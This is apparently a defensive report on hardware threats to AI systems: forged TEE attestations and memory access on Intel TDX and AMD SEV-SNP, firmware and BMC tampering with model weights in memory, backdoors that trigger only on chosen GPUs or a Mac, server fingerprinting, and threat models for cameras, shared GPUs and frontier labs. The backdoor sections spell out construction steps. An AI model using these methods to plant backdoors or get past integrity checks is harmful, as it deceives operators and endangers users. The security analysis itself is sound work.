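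On Intel TDX, one missing write is enough to break the separation between virtual machines. Trusted firmware manages the virtual machines' page tables and clears each new table before use. If the clearing write is lost, the table keeps data that the attacker left there earlier. The attacker's virtual machine can then access any location in memory.

De Meulemeester and colleagues used this access to switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, copy its memory in readable form, and then restore what they had changed. The victim saw no sign of the attack. The attack works only in TDX's default mode, because an optional, stronger mode detects tampering with another virtual machine's data.

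They could also forge an attestation, which the stronger mode doesn't prevent. The attacker starts a virtual machine with any software they like, then replaces its recorded fingerprint with that of an approved program. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the key management service would then send this machine the key to the weights, and the attacker could steal the model.

### How a stolen CPU key affects the GPU

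A customer verifies an attestation by checking its signature, and anyone who has a machine's attestation key can produce a valid signature on any computer.

This also undermines NVIDIA's confidential computing. A GPU can sign a report that it is a genuine NVIDIA chip in confidential mode, but the customer also needs to know that that particular GPU will process their data. The customer relies on the confidential virtual machine on the CPU for that assurance, the TEE.fail researchers told SecurityWeek. If the attacker can forge the CPU's attestation, the customer has no reliable evidence about which GPU is connected.

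Suppose a dishonest operator has two computers. The first has an ordinary GPU and no protection, and the second has a genuine confidential GPU. When a customer asks the first computer for proof that it is safe, the operator replies with a CPU attestation signed with a stolen key and a GPU report from the second computer. Both signatures are valid, so the customer sends a prompt to the first computer, where the operator can read it.

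Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this with two applications, one of them a chatbot interface. Both used Phala Network's software for running programs inside TDX, and both passed NVIDIA's attestation check while running without any TEE. The researchers didn't have to break into an NVIDIA GPU or steal a key from one.

### FABRICKED and other software attacks

Some attacks need only privileged software, so disabling interposers wouldn't make TEEs safe from the operator. In FABRICKED, the attacker controls the hypervisor and the UEFI, the firmware that starts the computer. Schlüter and colleagues note that AMD explicitly treats both as untrusted, so the attack falls within SEV-SNP's threat model.

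An AMD server processor consists of several smaller chips joined by a network called Infinity Fabric, which routes memory requests. When SEV-SNP starts, a security processor fills in a table that records who may access each page of memory. The UEFI sets some of the routing rules, and Schlüter and colleagues changed them so that the security processor's writes to the table never reached memory. SEV-SNP reported a successful start, but the table still held whatever the hypervisor had put there. DDRop has a similar result but uses a circuit board, rather than changed settings, to drop the writes.

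Once they controlled the table, the researchers could turn on debug mode after the customer had checked the attestation. The debug setting is encrypted, so they couldn't write the value they wanted directly. But no integrity check protects it, and a random change to the ciphertext has a 50 per cent chance of switching debug mode on, so an attacker needs 2 attempts on average. The researchers averaged 1.97 over 1,006 trials, and the process took about 1.6 milliseconds. They could then read and change all of the virtual machine's memory. They could also forge attestations, which worked every time.

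The researchers tested one server processor from AMD's latest generation, Zen 5, and didn't try the attack on a commercial cloud. Some motherboards accept only firmware signed by their manufacturer, which could stop an outside hacker who had taken over the hypervisor. This restriction wouldn't necessarily stop a large cloud company, since many design their own motherboards. The researchers couldn't analyze Intel's design in the same way because Intel doesn't publish enough about it.

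AMD has fixed FABRICKED, but researchers disclosed two more attacks on SEV-SNP in November 2026. *Mior* (2026) describes another way to misdirect the security processor's writes, this time to a device the attacker controls. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the attack gave access to a protected virtual machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts, even with ciphertext hiding on. The attacker must control the hypervisor and the UEFI, and also needs a device such as a graphics card.

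The other attack, *SKYFALL*, uses data that the processor leaves in its cache. It requires only control of the hypervisor, so it is more useful to someone who has hacked a server remotely. In a test, the researchers recovered a disk-encryption key from a protected virtual machine. They had changed the machine's kernel to pause at a convenient moment, but they say a real attacker could use an existing tool to step through the program instead.

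An attacker can also steal the secret behind a chip's signatures with software alone. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes extracting a root secret from AMD's older EPYC Milan processors without physical access. AMD's chips derive their attestation keys from such secrets, so an attacker who has one may be able to sign a report that claims newer firmware than the machine has.

### Who counts as the operator?

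Locks and guards protect a server from outsiders, but not from its operator, who controls them. Chuang and colleagues found that many applications use trusted execution environments (TEEs) to avoid trusting the operator.

The need for physical access is still an obstacle. The DDRop attacker needs only one brief visit to install the board, but must also control the server's hypervisor and UEFI. In a large cloud company, the technician who can open the server may not have that control, and the administrator who has it may never enter the building. A dishonest employee would then need an accomplice, but the company itself would not, nor would a government that could force the company to cooperate. De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention attackers who plant a board while a server is being delivered.

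Physical access is no obstacle when the operator keeps the machine at home. Some cryptocurrency networks accept any computer with a valid attestation, wherever it is. Chuang and colleagues attacked one such network, Secret, which was worth about $57 million and whose validating machines all share a master key. They recovered the key through one machine and could then read the whole network's confidential data. An AI model has a similar weakness if its owner sends a full copy of the weights to many sites, because a thief has to break into only one.

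Pattern Labs and Anthropic list a customer's own premises as one place where a developer might want to use confidential computing. The customer controls the building and the software there, and can take as much time as they like. A TEE may still deter a business that does not want to break its contract. But a determined customer with the right skills could probably get the weights, particularly now that the DDRop researchers are publishing their board designs.

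The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, aims to make access by the machine's owner "not an economically or logically viable attack", a goal that Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote. It doesn't claim that a TEE makes theft impossible. When people believed the equipment cost $170,000, the price alone might have put off some attackers. With equipment at $159, the protection comes almost entirely from locked doors, staff checks and the skill the attack requires.

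### What TEEs still protect, and what could improve them

A TEE is still worth using on a rented server. It stops someone who controls the hypervisor from reading the TEE's memory directly, so they have to find a new flaw in an up-to-date TEE or get physical access to the hardware. This makes a large difference against a remote hacker or a curious administrator. A copy of main memory, whether from a crash report or a stolen module, will also contain mostly ciphertext.

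Firmware updates can fix mistakes like the one behind FABRICKED. Schlüter and colleagues proposed that the security processor lock the routing rules before it starts SEV-SNP, then recheck the memory layout. AMD lists security firmware for Mior and a processor update for SKYFALL, both dated 12 August 2026. The Hacker News reports that AMD planned to send server makers the full platform updates for SKYFALL in November and for Mior in December.

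A cloud customer can't install these updates, so the fix depends on the party the TEE is supposed to keep out. The customer can insist on an attestation that shows recent firmware, but an attacker who can forge attestations can get around this requirement. Researchers have a similar problem when they report a flaw. Schlüter and colleagues note that cloud companies need to know early so they can install the fix, even though they may be the attackers.

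No firmware update will stop TEE.fail on existing Intel servers. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that firmware can't change the memory encryption, and the researchers expect interposers to remain a threat for the foreseeable future. A lasting solution needs new processors that encrypt the same data differently each time it is written and detect when old data has been put back in memory. The loss of speed and memory capacity must also be small enough for customers to accept.

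Some cryptocurrency projects are adding checks on where a machine is, for example by accepting only processors known to be in a secure data centre. A key stolen from a server in somebody's garage would then be useless. This check wouldn't stop a data centre's own staff from tapping an accepted machine, so customers again have to trust the cloud company's physical security.

A model's owner can use the same kind of list to decide which machines may receive the key to the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest recording every use of the key, and keeping the key management service offline except when a server needs to load the model. These measures make it harder for a rogue machine to get the key unnoticed. They don't protect the weights once an approved machine has loaded them, so a developer who sends a model to an untrusted customer's building should assume that the customer may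 eventually copy it.

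## Can a model whose file passes every check still misbehave on a given machine?

Developers can protect a model's files in much the same way that attestation identifies the software that started on a machine. NVIDIA lists a hash of every file in a model, including the weights and configuration, and signs the bundle just before publishing it. A customer who downloads the model recalculates the hashes, which won't match if even one weight has changed. This check is quick and reliable, but it covers the files on disk, not the copies in memory that the model runs from.

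After the check has finished, a component with enough privileges can still change the weights in memory, any add-on such as a LoRA, or the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure and turn chatbots* (2026) quotes a report in which Eclypsium, a firmware security company, calls this an "integrity gap".

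Someone may also have tampered with the machine before the customer received it. Or the weights in memory may be exactly what the publisher signed, but behave differently on one kind of chip.

### What firmware and devices can reach

Most servers contain a second, smaller computer called a *baseboard management controller*, or BMC. It stays on even when the server is off, so staff can repair the machine remotely. According to *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026), a single login to the BMC provides access to the screen, keyboard, mouse and power switch, as well as the ability to update firmware and start the server from a different disk. An attacker with that login can take over the server without finding any flaw in its operating system.

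Restarting a server interrupts the model, so somebody would probably notice. Changing the server's memory while the model runs is harder to notice, and some controllers can at least read that memory. *DEFCON34 LightsOut* includes in its history of the field 2019 work in which researchers read a server's main memory from its controller.

Other devices, such as network cards, use *direct memory access* to read and write main memory themselves, which saves the processor from copying every byte. Security software on the processor generally doesn't detect these transfers. The IOMMU can restrict them, but the motherboard's firmware runs before the operating system sets those limits and may be able to weaken them.

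An attacker who can write to the right memory has a much easier job than one who uses Rowhammer. Privileged firmware can write the new values directly, without searching for weak memory cells.

Flaws in management controllers are common enough to take seriously. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in data-centre controller firmware and built nine working exploits. Criminals and spies are also interested in these flaws. In June 2025 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC, a widely used controller product, to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. The flaw let a remote attacker bypass the login and was reportedly the first controller flaw in the catalogue (Cyber Security News, 2026).

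### Eclypsium's demonstration

On 29 October 2026, Eclypsium published a demonstration of what such access could do to a chatbot. The researchers altered a model's weights remotely, according to a Taiwanese news story by 何 (2026), *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*. In one case, the altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another, it advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. Eclypsium said an attack could take less than a minute and that users would notice nothing.

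A smaller change might be harder to spot. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) quotes Eclypsium's warning that an altered model could favour an unsafe software library or write code that checks security certificates less strictly. Programmers make these mistakes too, so a reviewer who found one would have little reason to suspect the server.

The attack requires privileged access to the machine. Geller reports that the easiest target is the host computer, including its operating system, kernel and graphics drivers. An attacker who already controls the kernel doesn't need to tamper with a chip, although CNN's headline emphasized the hardware (Lyngaas, 2026, *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*). Firmware is more useful for staying hidden, or for returning after the owner has reinstalled everything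 else.

*Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), Eclypsium's own announcement, describes NVIDIA as a partner in the demonstration. But an NVIDIA spokesperson told reporters that the industry already knew about these hypothetical scenarios and that strong protections on memory access effectively block this kind of attack. 何 reports that two independent hardware security experts endorsed the findings and that Eclypsium briefed CISA and the National Security Agency. Eclypsium also said that the problem isn't specific to NVIDIA's products.

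The experts and NVIDIA could both be right, because anyone who can write to a model's memory can change its answers, but good protection can keep most attackers from getting that access. The demonstration assumes the access, so it can't show how often an attacker would obtain it. Protections such as the IOMMU and confidential computing work only if they are switched on, and FABRICKED showed that malicious firmware can sometimes undermine them.

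Eclypsium sells a product that checks GPUs, servers and management controllers in AI data centres, and a frightening demonstration helps to sell it. Its claims about how common the danger is therefore deserve caution. Its commercial interest matters less for the basic mechanism, which hardly anyone disputes.

### Parts that arrive already compromised

An attacker can also tamper with a server before a customer starts using it. In 2019 Eclypsium disclosed an attack called Cloudborne, in which malicious code in a rented server's management controller stayed there when the next customer took over the machine. Eclypsium explains that such code survives reinstalling the operating system. The new customer could install a clean system, download a correctly signed model, and still run it on a machine that a previous customer controlled.

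Attackers can also compromise a machine through malicious firmware updates. *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware* describes two 2025 flaws that could let malicious firmware stay on the management controller permanently. One resulted from an incomplete fix for an earlier flaw that NVIDIA had found. If attackers took over the servers that distribute updates, customers could install malicious firmware, believing it was genuine, and the controller wouldn't reject it.

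The evidence for these threats varies a lot:

| Evidence | Examples |
|---|---|
| Attackers have done it | Exploiting the MegaRAC login flaw; iLOBleed, a malicious program found in the management controller of HP servers in 2021 |
| Researchers have found or demonstrated a way | Cloudborne; persistent firmware on Supermicro boards; Eclypsium's altered weights |
| Mainly laboratory designs | Malicious circuits hidden in AI chips |

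None of the cases in the first row involved changing an AI model's answers. They do show that attackers use this layer, which is weaker evidence than a recorded attack on a model but stronger than a design on paper.

Counterfeit parts are hard to place in the table. Osborne warns that counterfeit chips are entering global distribution channels, and Eclypsium claims that some AI hardware arrives with tampered or counterfeit components. But a counterfeiter usually wants money, not control of the machine, and has no reason to care which model the chip will run. Relabeling a worn or cheaper chip as a better one may leave the buyer with crashes and wrong calculations, much as the manufacturing defects behind silent data corruption do.

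A hardware Trojan is a circuit added to a chip as deliberate sabotage. It does nothing until it receives a rare signal, so ordinary tests are unlikely to activate it. If the signal is one particular pattern of 64 bits, a tester trying a billion random patterns a second would need about 585 years on average to hit it. Testers can also examine the circuit itself, but that usually means taking a chip apart, and the chip that the customer installs may not match the sample.

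A saboteur would also have trouble targeting a particular model, because a chip takes years to design and manufacture, and most of the models it will run don't exist when it is designed. It is probably much easier to build a Trojan that leaks data or shuts the chip down than one that changes a particular model's advice about chest pain. Attackers who want to change a model's answers would more likely use firmware, because they can update it once they know the target.

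Some governments want AI suppliers to keep better records of what their systems contain. Cyber Security News describes G7 guidance on a "bill of materials" for AI, which covers infrastructure as well as models and datasets. When someone discovers a flaw, the list helps an owner find the affected machines, but it wouldn't reveal a tampered part with the right label.

### Why two good chips give different answers

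A model can behave differently on two machines even if nobody has tampered with either one. Computers store most decimal numbers only approximately, and the rounding depends on the order of the calculation. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven significant digits, and near 100 million it can represent only every eighth whole number. So:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

The computer rounds 100,000,001 back to 100,000,000, and the 1 disappears. If it does the subtraction first, the 1 survives:

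(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

GPUs add up long lists of numbers by splitting them into groups, and different GPUs group them differently. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 10,000 numbers, each equal to 0.01, whose squares should add up to exactly 1. An NVIDIA A100 gives 0.99999994, and the newer H100 gives 0.99999905.

Differences of less than a millionth rarely matter. If an image network scores a picture 9.1 for "cat" and 4.3 for "dog", no rounding error of this size will change its answer. But if the two scores are almost equal, rounding decides:

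| GPU | Score for "cat" | Score for "dog" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.200002 | 3.200001 | Cat |
| Second | 3.200000 | 3.200001 | Dog |

### Turning a rounding error into a backdoor

Möller and colleagues deliberately create such a tie. Their attacker supplies the model or alters it before the victim installs it, and knows that the victim uses different GPUs for testing and for the service. The attacker wants one chosen picture to get the right label on the test GPU and the wrong label on the service's GPU.

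First, the attacker trains the model a little further until the two highest scores for that picture are nearly equal. The training also penalises other changes, so the model's outputs for other pictures change little. The attacker can use the standard training method for this step, which calculates how each weight affects the scores.

That method can't control rounding errors, so the second step is trial and error. The attacker makes 256 slightly different copies of the model and runs them on both GPUs until one copy gives a different answer on each. Half of the copies have five flipped bits in their weights, and the other half have some of their neurons reordered. Reordering neurons together with their connections changes nothing in exact arithmetic, but it makes the GPU add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. If no copy works, the attacker repeats both steps, up to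 six times.

Möller and colleagues tested this on three image networks: ResNet-18, EfficientNetV2-S and a Vision Transformer. They used an H100, an A40, an older Quadro RTX 6000, and an A100 both whole and partitioned with NVIDIA's MIG technology. For each pair of GPUs, they made 100 attempts, each with a different picture. At 32-bit precision, the attack succeeded at least about 94 per cent of the time, except when ResNet-18 ran on the whole and the partitioned A100, where its results were identical and there was no difference to exploit. The altered models typically kept 99.8 per cent of their original performance.

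For the other two networks, partitioning the same model of chip was enough to trigger the backdoor. A company that tests on a whole A100 and then rents out slices of it might therefore miss the backdoor.

The attacker can also target one GPU and leave the model's answer correct on all the others. This worked in 64 to 99 per cent of attempts, depending on the network and the GPU.

The attack is less flexible than these percentages suggest. It targets particular pictures the attacker has chosen in advance, and it stopped working well when a model had to misclassify more than four of them. The submitted picture must also match the chosen one almost exactly. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the backdoor survived random changes of up to about 0.0001, but an ordinary picture file stores brightness in steps of about 0.004. A second photograph of the same scene would probably not trigger the backdoor.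 The attack therefore better suits someone who can submit a prepared file, for example to a service that screens uploaded images, than someone who wants to fool a camera.

Möller and colleagues also tested several defences. Processing pictures in batches changes the rounding, but the results were erratic: depending on the models and GPUs, nearly all of the backdoors still worked, or about half, or a fifth, or almost none. Lower-precision arithmetic did better, and a little extra training on clean pictures did best:

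| Defence | Vision Transformer | ResNet-18 | EfficientNetV2-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-precision arithmetic | about 25% | about 10% | about 20% |
| One step of extra training | 6.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Three steps of extra training | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The figures measure how often the backdoor still worked. Extra training is effective because it moves the scores away from the artificial tie. It also changes the weights, so the file no longer matches the publisher's signature. The owner has to test and sign the new version, and can no longer easily prove that the model is the one they downloaded.

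### Language models that behave differently on a Mac

By the end of 2026, researchers had done something similar with language models, without relying on one exact input. *FloatDoor* (Eisenbarth, 2026) describes a backdoor in Qwen3-4B, an Alibaba model with four billion weights. One LoRA amplifies the small numerical differences between platforms until they form a recognisable pattern, and a second links the pattern for one platform to a harmful behaviour. The tests covered NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPUs, and server processors from Amazon and Alibaba. In a final experiment, the model reliably wrote code with exploitable security flaws on the chosen platform and behaved normally elsewhere.

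In *Weight2Shell* (2026), CertiK, a security company that works mostly on blockchains, connected OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to an altered Qwen model and typed "hello Mr Andersen". The Calculator app opened when the model ran on a Mac, but when it ran on an A100 GPU in the cloud, Codex replied politely and opened nothing. The weight files on the two machines had identical hashes, and the model never checked which device it was running on.

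This attack depends on how a machine treats extremely small numbers. Some combinations of hardware and software round them to zero, which usually does no harm because they are too small to affect an answer. When CertiK doubled 2⁻¹³⁰, about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁰, the A100 gave the correct result and the Mac gave zero. The same happened with all 4,096 values in the test, roughly half of them positive and half negative.

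Each neuron in certain layers multiplies two numbers, one of which acts as a gate. The neuron contributes nothing if the gate is exactly zero, but even a tiny nonzero value keeps it active and lets training make use of it. CertiK first trained the model to request a tool, then trained a gate that suppressed the request on the A100. On the Mac, the gate became zero, so the suppression disappeared. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) adds that the same approach could make a model answer requests it would normally refuse.

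Both attacks require the victim to install the attacker's model, and neither lets anyone alter a trustworthy model from outside. But many companies download models that strangers have adapted. A signature on such a model proves only who published it, so a model published by the attacker will still have a valid signature.

### Identifying a server from its answers

An attacker who builds a backdoor for one platform must know which platform the victim uses, and the model's answers can reveal it. Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, asked Qwen2.5-7B whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. The correct answer is no. On an A100, the model gave "Yes" a probability of 38 per cent. On an H100, "Yes" and "No" were equally likely. With different serving software on an H100, "Yes" rose to 56 per cent, so the model answered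 incorrectly.

The answers to many such questions can together identify the system, though a single answer reveals little. The researchers built 30 systems from four serving programs, six *attention backends* (the software that calculates how words relate to one another) and three NVIDIA GPUs. They asked the model yes-or-no questions, had it find rare words and numbers they had placed in longer texts, and told it to repeat a sentence 100 times. They then trained a classifier to recognise each component from the answers.

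The results depended on *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At zero, the model always picks the most likely word. The table gives average accuracy across three models.

| Component | Random guessing | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving program | 25% | 100% | 80% | 76% | 76% |
| Attention backend | 17% | 100% | 71% | 58% | 46% |
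| GPU | 33% | 100% | 78% | 59% | 58% |

At temperature zero, as few as 113 prompts were enough to identify everything. At higher temperatures, the researchers asked each question 50 times, and that repetition could look suspicious on a real service.

The attacker has to know the model and its system prompt, and build a copy of every system the victim might be using. Wimbauer and colleagues consider this infeasible for private systems such as those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The attack is realistic against a company that runs a public model with public software. An attacker who identifies the victim's system could use that knowledge to choose a backdoor or to look up known flaws in the serving program.

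Customers can use the same method to check whether a cloud company has given them the GPU they are paying for. Hiding the fingerprint would stop the leak, but customers would lose this check. It would also be difficult, because the provider would have to make different hardware and software round in the same way, or add noise to answers that some customers need to be repeatable.

### How much do the available checks catch?

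A device with signed firmware accepts only updates signed by the manufacturer. This stops crude tampering and is worth insisting on when buying servers. The protection fails if the code that enforces the check has a flaw. Vulners' *CVE-2022-42275* describes such a flaw in the management controller of NVIDIA's DGX servers. It let software on the server overwrite the chip that stores the start-up firmware, bypassing the secure-boot protections without a login.

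A more recent flaw affected many manufacturers. It let Google's researchers bypass Secure Boot, which is meant to stop a computer from starting an operating system that lacks an approved signature. They took over a test machine while it was booting over a network, then disabled the signature check in its memory. The machine started an unsigned operating system even though Secure Boot was still on. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw That Can Bypass* (2026) traces the flaw to a 2008 mistake in open-source code that most hardware makers use. An attacker has to reach the machine during the short time it is booting, and must know its exact firmware version to do more than crash it. A fix exists, but each manufacturer has to deliver it for each server model.

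A *measured start*, the first step in attestation, records what software ran but doesn't block anything by itself. It detects genuine but old firmware with a known flaw better than signatures do. An attacker like the one in Google's test could still escape detection, because changing the firmware in memory leaves the stored copy intact, and code inside the firmware may be able to falsify later measurements.

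Neither method covers what happens after startup. If a server last restarted in June, a clean record from June is no evidence about its memory in September.

Checksums of the weights in memory can fill some of this gap, and they would catch a change like Eclypsium's if the checking program is trustworthy. An attacker who controls the kernel could show that program a clean copy of the weights, or change the weights only briefly. A check that runs once a minute has about a one-in-six chance of catching a ten-second change made at a random time, and an attacker who knows the schedule can avoid the check. The check should therefore run at unpredictable times, in a part of the system that the host can't control, and cover the system prompt, LoRAs and program code as well as the weights.

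Checksums don't help against FloatDoor or Weight2Shell, because the weights in memory are what the publisher intended. For these attacks, CertiK advises auditing a model on the machine where it will run. The test should use the same GPU, partitioning, number format, software versions and batch sizes as the real service, since any of them can change the rounding. FloatDoor needs no special prompt, so a security review of the model's code on the target platform should have a good chance of finding it. A test on the right GPU would still almost certainly miss a backdoor that affects only one picture.

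A reviewer can also run the same prompts on two platforms and compare the answers. Some answers will differ for harmless reasons, as with the World Cup question, so the reviewer can't treat every mismatch as an attack. If only one machine's answer includes a request to run a program, that difference deserves much more attention than a different word in a greeting.

Owners can also limit the damage without knowing which check has failed, by requiring a person to approve commands before they run. In CertiK's test, Codex already had permission to run commands on the computer. If approval had been required, the model could still have issued the command to open Calculator, but the app would not have opened until somebody approved the command.

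## Which of these threats belong in a particular system's threat model?

Few owners have the resources to defend a model against every attack on its hardware, so they have to choose which attacks to defend against. Past attacks give some guidance, though the record covers crude methods much better than subtle ones.

### What attackers have done outside laboratories

The best-documented attacks on the hardware behind AI are drone strikes. In March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, the strikes disrupted the power supply and set off fire-suppression systems that caused water damage. In September, AWS told customers that it couldn't restore data stored only at two of the sites. Most customers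 had been able to resume work in other regions using backups or surviving copies.

In October, Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centres owned by Yandex, sometimes called Russia's Google. The sites housed Yandex's three supercomputers, which run on NVIDIA A100s that Russia will struggle to replace. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* describes a strike on Russia's biggest data centre as part of a series that appeared to target the country's AI plans.

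Keeping a copy of the model in another region helps against a drone attack, but memory encryption and attestation don't. The copy also gives attackers another place to steal the weights from, so a developer with valuable weights has to guard it as carefully as the original.

The known leaks of model weights required no skill with hardware. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) notes that a leading model had already leaked permanently at least once, and perhaps twice. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral, and both leaks apparently started with people who already had a copy.

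Changing a model's behaviour can be just as simple. Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* reports that an intruder swapped the company's hosted DeepSeek model for a public version altered to stop refusing requests. The replacement answered customers for 53 hours. It matched the original on two capability tests but refused only 1 of 100 harmful requests, while the original refused 98. Researchers have weakened safety training with carefully chosen bit flips, but this intruder simply replaced the weights, and the notice mentions no hardware tampering.

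People sometimes force their way into data centres. RAND describes a robbery in Chicago in which attackers overpowered a guard and took server equipment, the fourth break-in at that site in two years. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, armed soldiers broke into data centres across the country. RAND doesn't connect either case to AI models. Weights in a GPU's memory normally fade soon after the power goes off, so a thief who steals a server would look for them on its disks, where encryption can protect them.

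There is much less evidence that attackers use the subtler methods. Criminals have attacked servers' management controllers, but the research on Rowhammer, power measurements and memory interposers consists of demonstrations and documents no use of these methods against somebody else's AI model. RAND looked for real cases of every method on its list. For side channels, it found decades of espionage, including a CIA operation that used microphones to pick up leaks from an Egyptian cipher machine, but its examples involving AI chips all come from research.

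The lack of public cases doesn't show that there were none. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. Suppose that only one attack in 20 comes to light. If there had been ten attacks, the chance that the public would have heard of none is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

or 60 per cent. With 100 attacks, it falls to 0.6 per cent. The silence is therefore fairly good evidence against widespread use, but it says little about a few attacks on very valuable targets.

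### Four questions for each asset

A threat model's author can start by listing the assets, such as the weights, users' text, the correctness of the answers, and the availability of the service. For each one, there are four questions to answer:

1. Who has each of the five kinds of access? The candidates include remote users, people who can watch the network, co-tenants, privileged operators, and anyone who can touch the machine or its parts. *SoK* also lists the hardware's manufacturer and the developers of third-party software among the parties to consider.
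2. What would the attack cost that person in equipment, skill, time, and risk of getting caught?
3. Is there a cheaper way to get the same result?
4. Who is responsible for the defence, and have they agreed to it?

The third question matters because a thief needs only one route. Suppose that stealing a set of weights would cost $5,000 with a stolen password, $50,000 with an interposer and a bribed technician, or $5 million by measuring power use. The weights are then only as safe as the $5,000 route. If better login security raises the cost of that route to $500,000, the thief will switch to the interposer, and more spending on logins will achieve nothing until the owner makes the interposer route more expensive too. Power measurement can stay out of the threat model until both other routes cost millions.

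Whether two routes give the same result depends on what the attacker wants. A commercial rival may be satisfied with *distillation*, training a new model on the original's answers. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw in an OpenAI feature that let researchers move records of a model's reasoning between models, which could make distillation cheaper. The flaw wouldn't help an attacker who needs the exact weights.

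Costs also differ between attackers. RAND points out that states build tools once and use them many times, so one more attack costs them much less than it would cost a newcomer. A threat model therefore needs separate cost estimates for a criminal and an intelligence agency.

When the author leaves a threat out, the record should give a reason, the party that bears the risk, and a condition for looking at the decision again. A company that rents a dedicated server for its own LoRA might write:

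| Excluded threat | Reason | Who bears the risk | Review if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit flips by other customers | Nobody else uses the machine | The cloud company, by contract | The service moves to a shared GPU or starts running users' code |
| Copying the LoRA through radio emissions | Researchers have recovered only a few hundred weights from a GPU | The company | Somebody recovers a whole LoRA |
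| Interposers | The attacker would need help inside the cloud company | The company | The data becomes valuable enough to justify a bribe |

A condition is more useful than an annual review alone, because a new attack may appear a week after the review.

### Three systems compared

Suppose a company sells a security camera that runs the company's own image-recognition network. A buyer can open the camera and study it for months. *SoK* puts such owners in its most privileged class of attacker because they can copy the camera's memory or connect to its debugging ports.

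If the network is an ordinary file on the camera, the easiest attack is to copy that file, so the company should first encrypt it and disable the debugging ports. After that, an attacker could still realistically copy the network by measuring the camera's power use or radio emissions, as researchers have done with small networks. The attacker needs to succeed on only one camera, because they all contain the same weights.

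People have little reason to make a camera they bought for themselves give wrong answers. They have more reason when the camera is there for someone else's benefit, such as one an employer installs to check whether a lorry driver is awake. Fault attacks then belong in the threat model too.

Suppose a small company rents part of a workstation GPU and runs a publicly available language model on it to summarise its customers' contracts. The company doesn't need to keep the weights secret, but it does need to protect the contracts and the accuracy of the summaries. An attacker can rent another share of the same card and run published Rowhammer code. They may not be able to choose which customer they share the card with, but they may not care if they only want to cause trouble or collect whatever data they find.

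The company can remove this threat by renting a whole card in its own virtual machine. If that costs 50 cents more an hour, it adds about $365 a month. If the company stays on the shared card, it should get the provider's written confirmation that error correction and the IOMMU are on. It can reasonably leave interposers out of its threat model and trust the provider's staff, unless one of its customers requires secrecy from the provider as well.

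A state interested in a frontier laboratory's model weights may be able to recruit a technician, tamper with a part before delivery, or spend years looking for an unknown flaw. Nearly every threat therefore belongs in the laboratory's threat model, with two partial exceptions.

According to RAND, many experts consider it infeasible to leak a full set of weights through a side channel, because the weights are so large and the channels so slow. A channel that leaked 1,000 bits a second would need about 250 years to leak a terabyte. But it could leak a 256-bit encryption key in about a quarter of a second, and that key may decrypt the weights. Side channels that reveal keys therefore belong in the threat model.

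Rowhammer is the other partial exception. The laboratory doesn't share its machines with other customers, but its own AI agents may run code on them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) counts misaligned or compromised models as insider threats, and its design keeps AI-conducted experiments outside the areas that hold the weights. If a laboratory let an agent run its own programs on a GPU that held the weights, the agent would have the same access as a co-tenant.

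| Threat | Camera | Shared GPU | Frontier laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying weights through power or radio | In | Out: the weights are public | Out for full weights, in for keys |
| Reading text through caches or leftover memory | Out, unless it runs other people's programs | In | In where different users' requests share hardware |
| Rowhammer | Out, unless it runs other people's programs | In | Out, unless agents or users run code beside the weights |
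| Faults caused by hand | In if the owner gains from wrong answers | Out | In, mainly against security chips |
| Interposers and other memory taps | In | Out: the company trusts the provider | In |
| Tampered firmware or parts | In for the manufacturer's suppliers | In, but the provider has to deal with it | In |
| Models with a backdoor for one kind of chip | Out if the company trains its own model | In if it downloads an adapted model | In through an insider or a supplier |
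| Destruction of the site | Out | In: keep a backup elsewhere | In |

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's levels offer a more detailed benchmark for the laboratory. RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights. Eight of these were probably infeasible for criminals and ordinary insiders but feasible for state-backed attackers, so a company that plans only for criminals could overlook them.

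Each level specifies the attackers a system should be able to stop and adds measures to those of the level below. The table lists the main measures for hardware and buildings.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Hardware and physical measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Processors that can block malicious code; an ordinary cloud data centre |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Guards and visitor logs; no weights on staff laptops |
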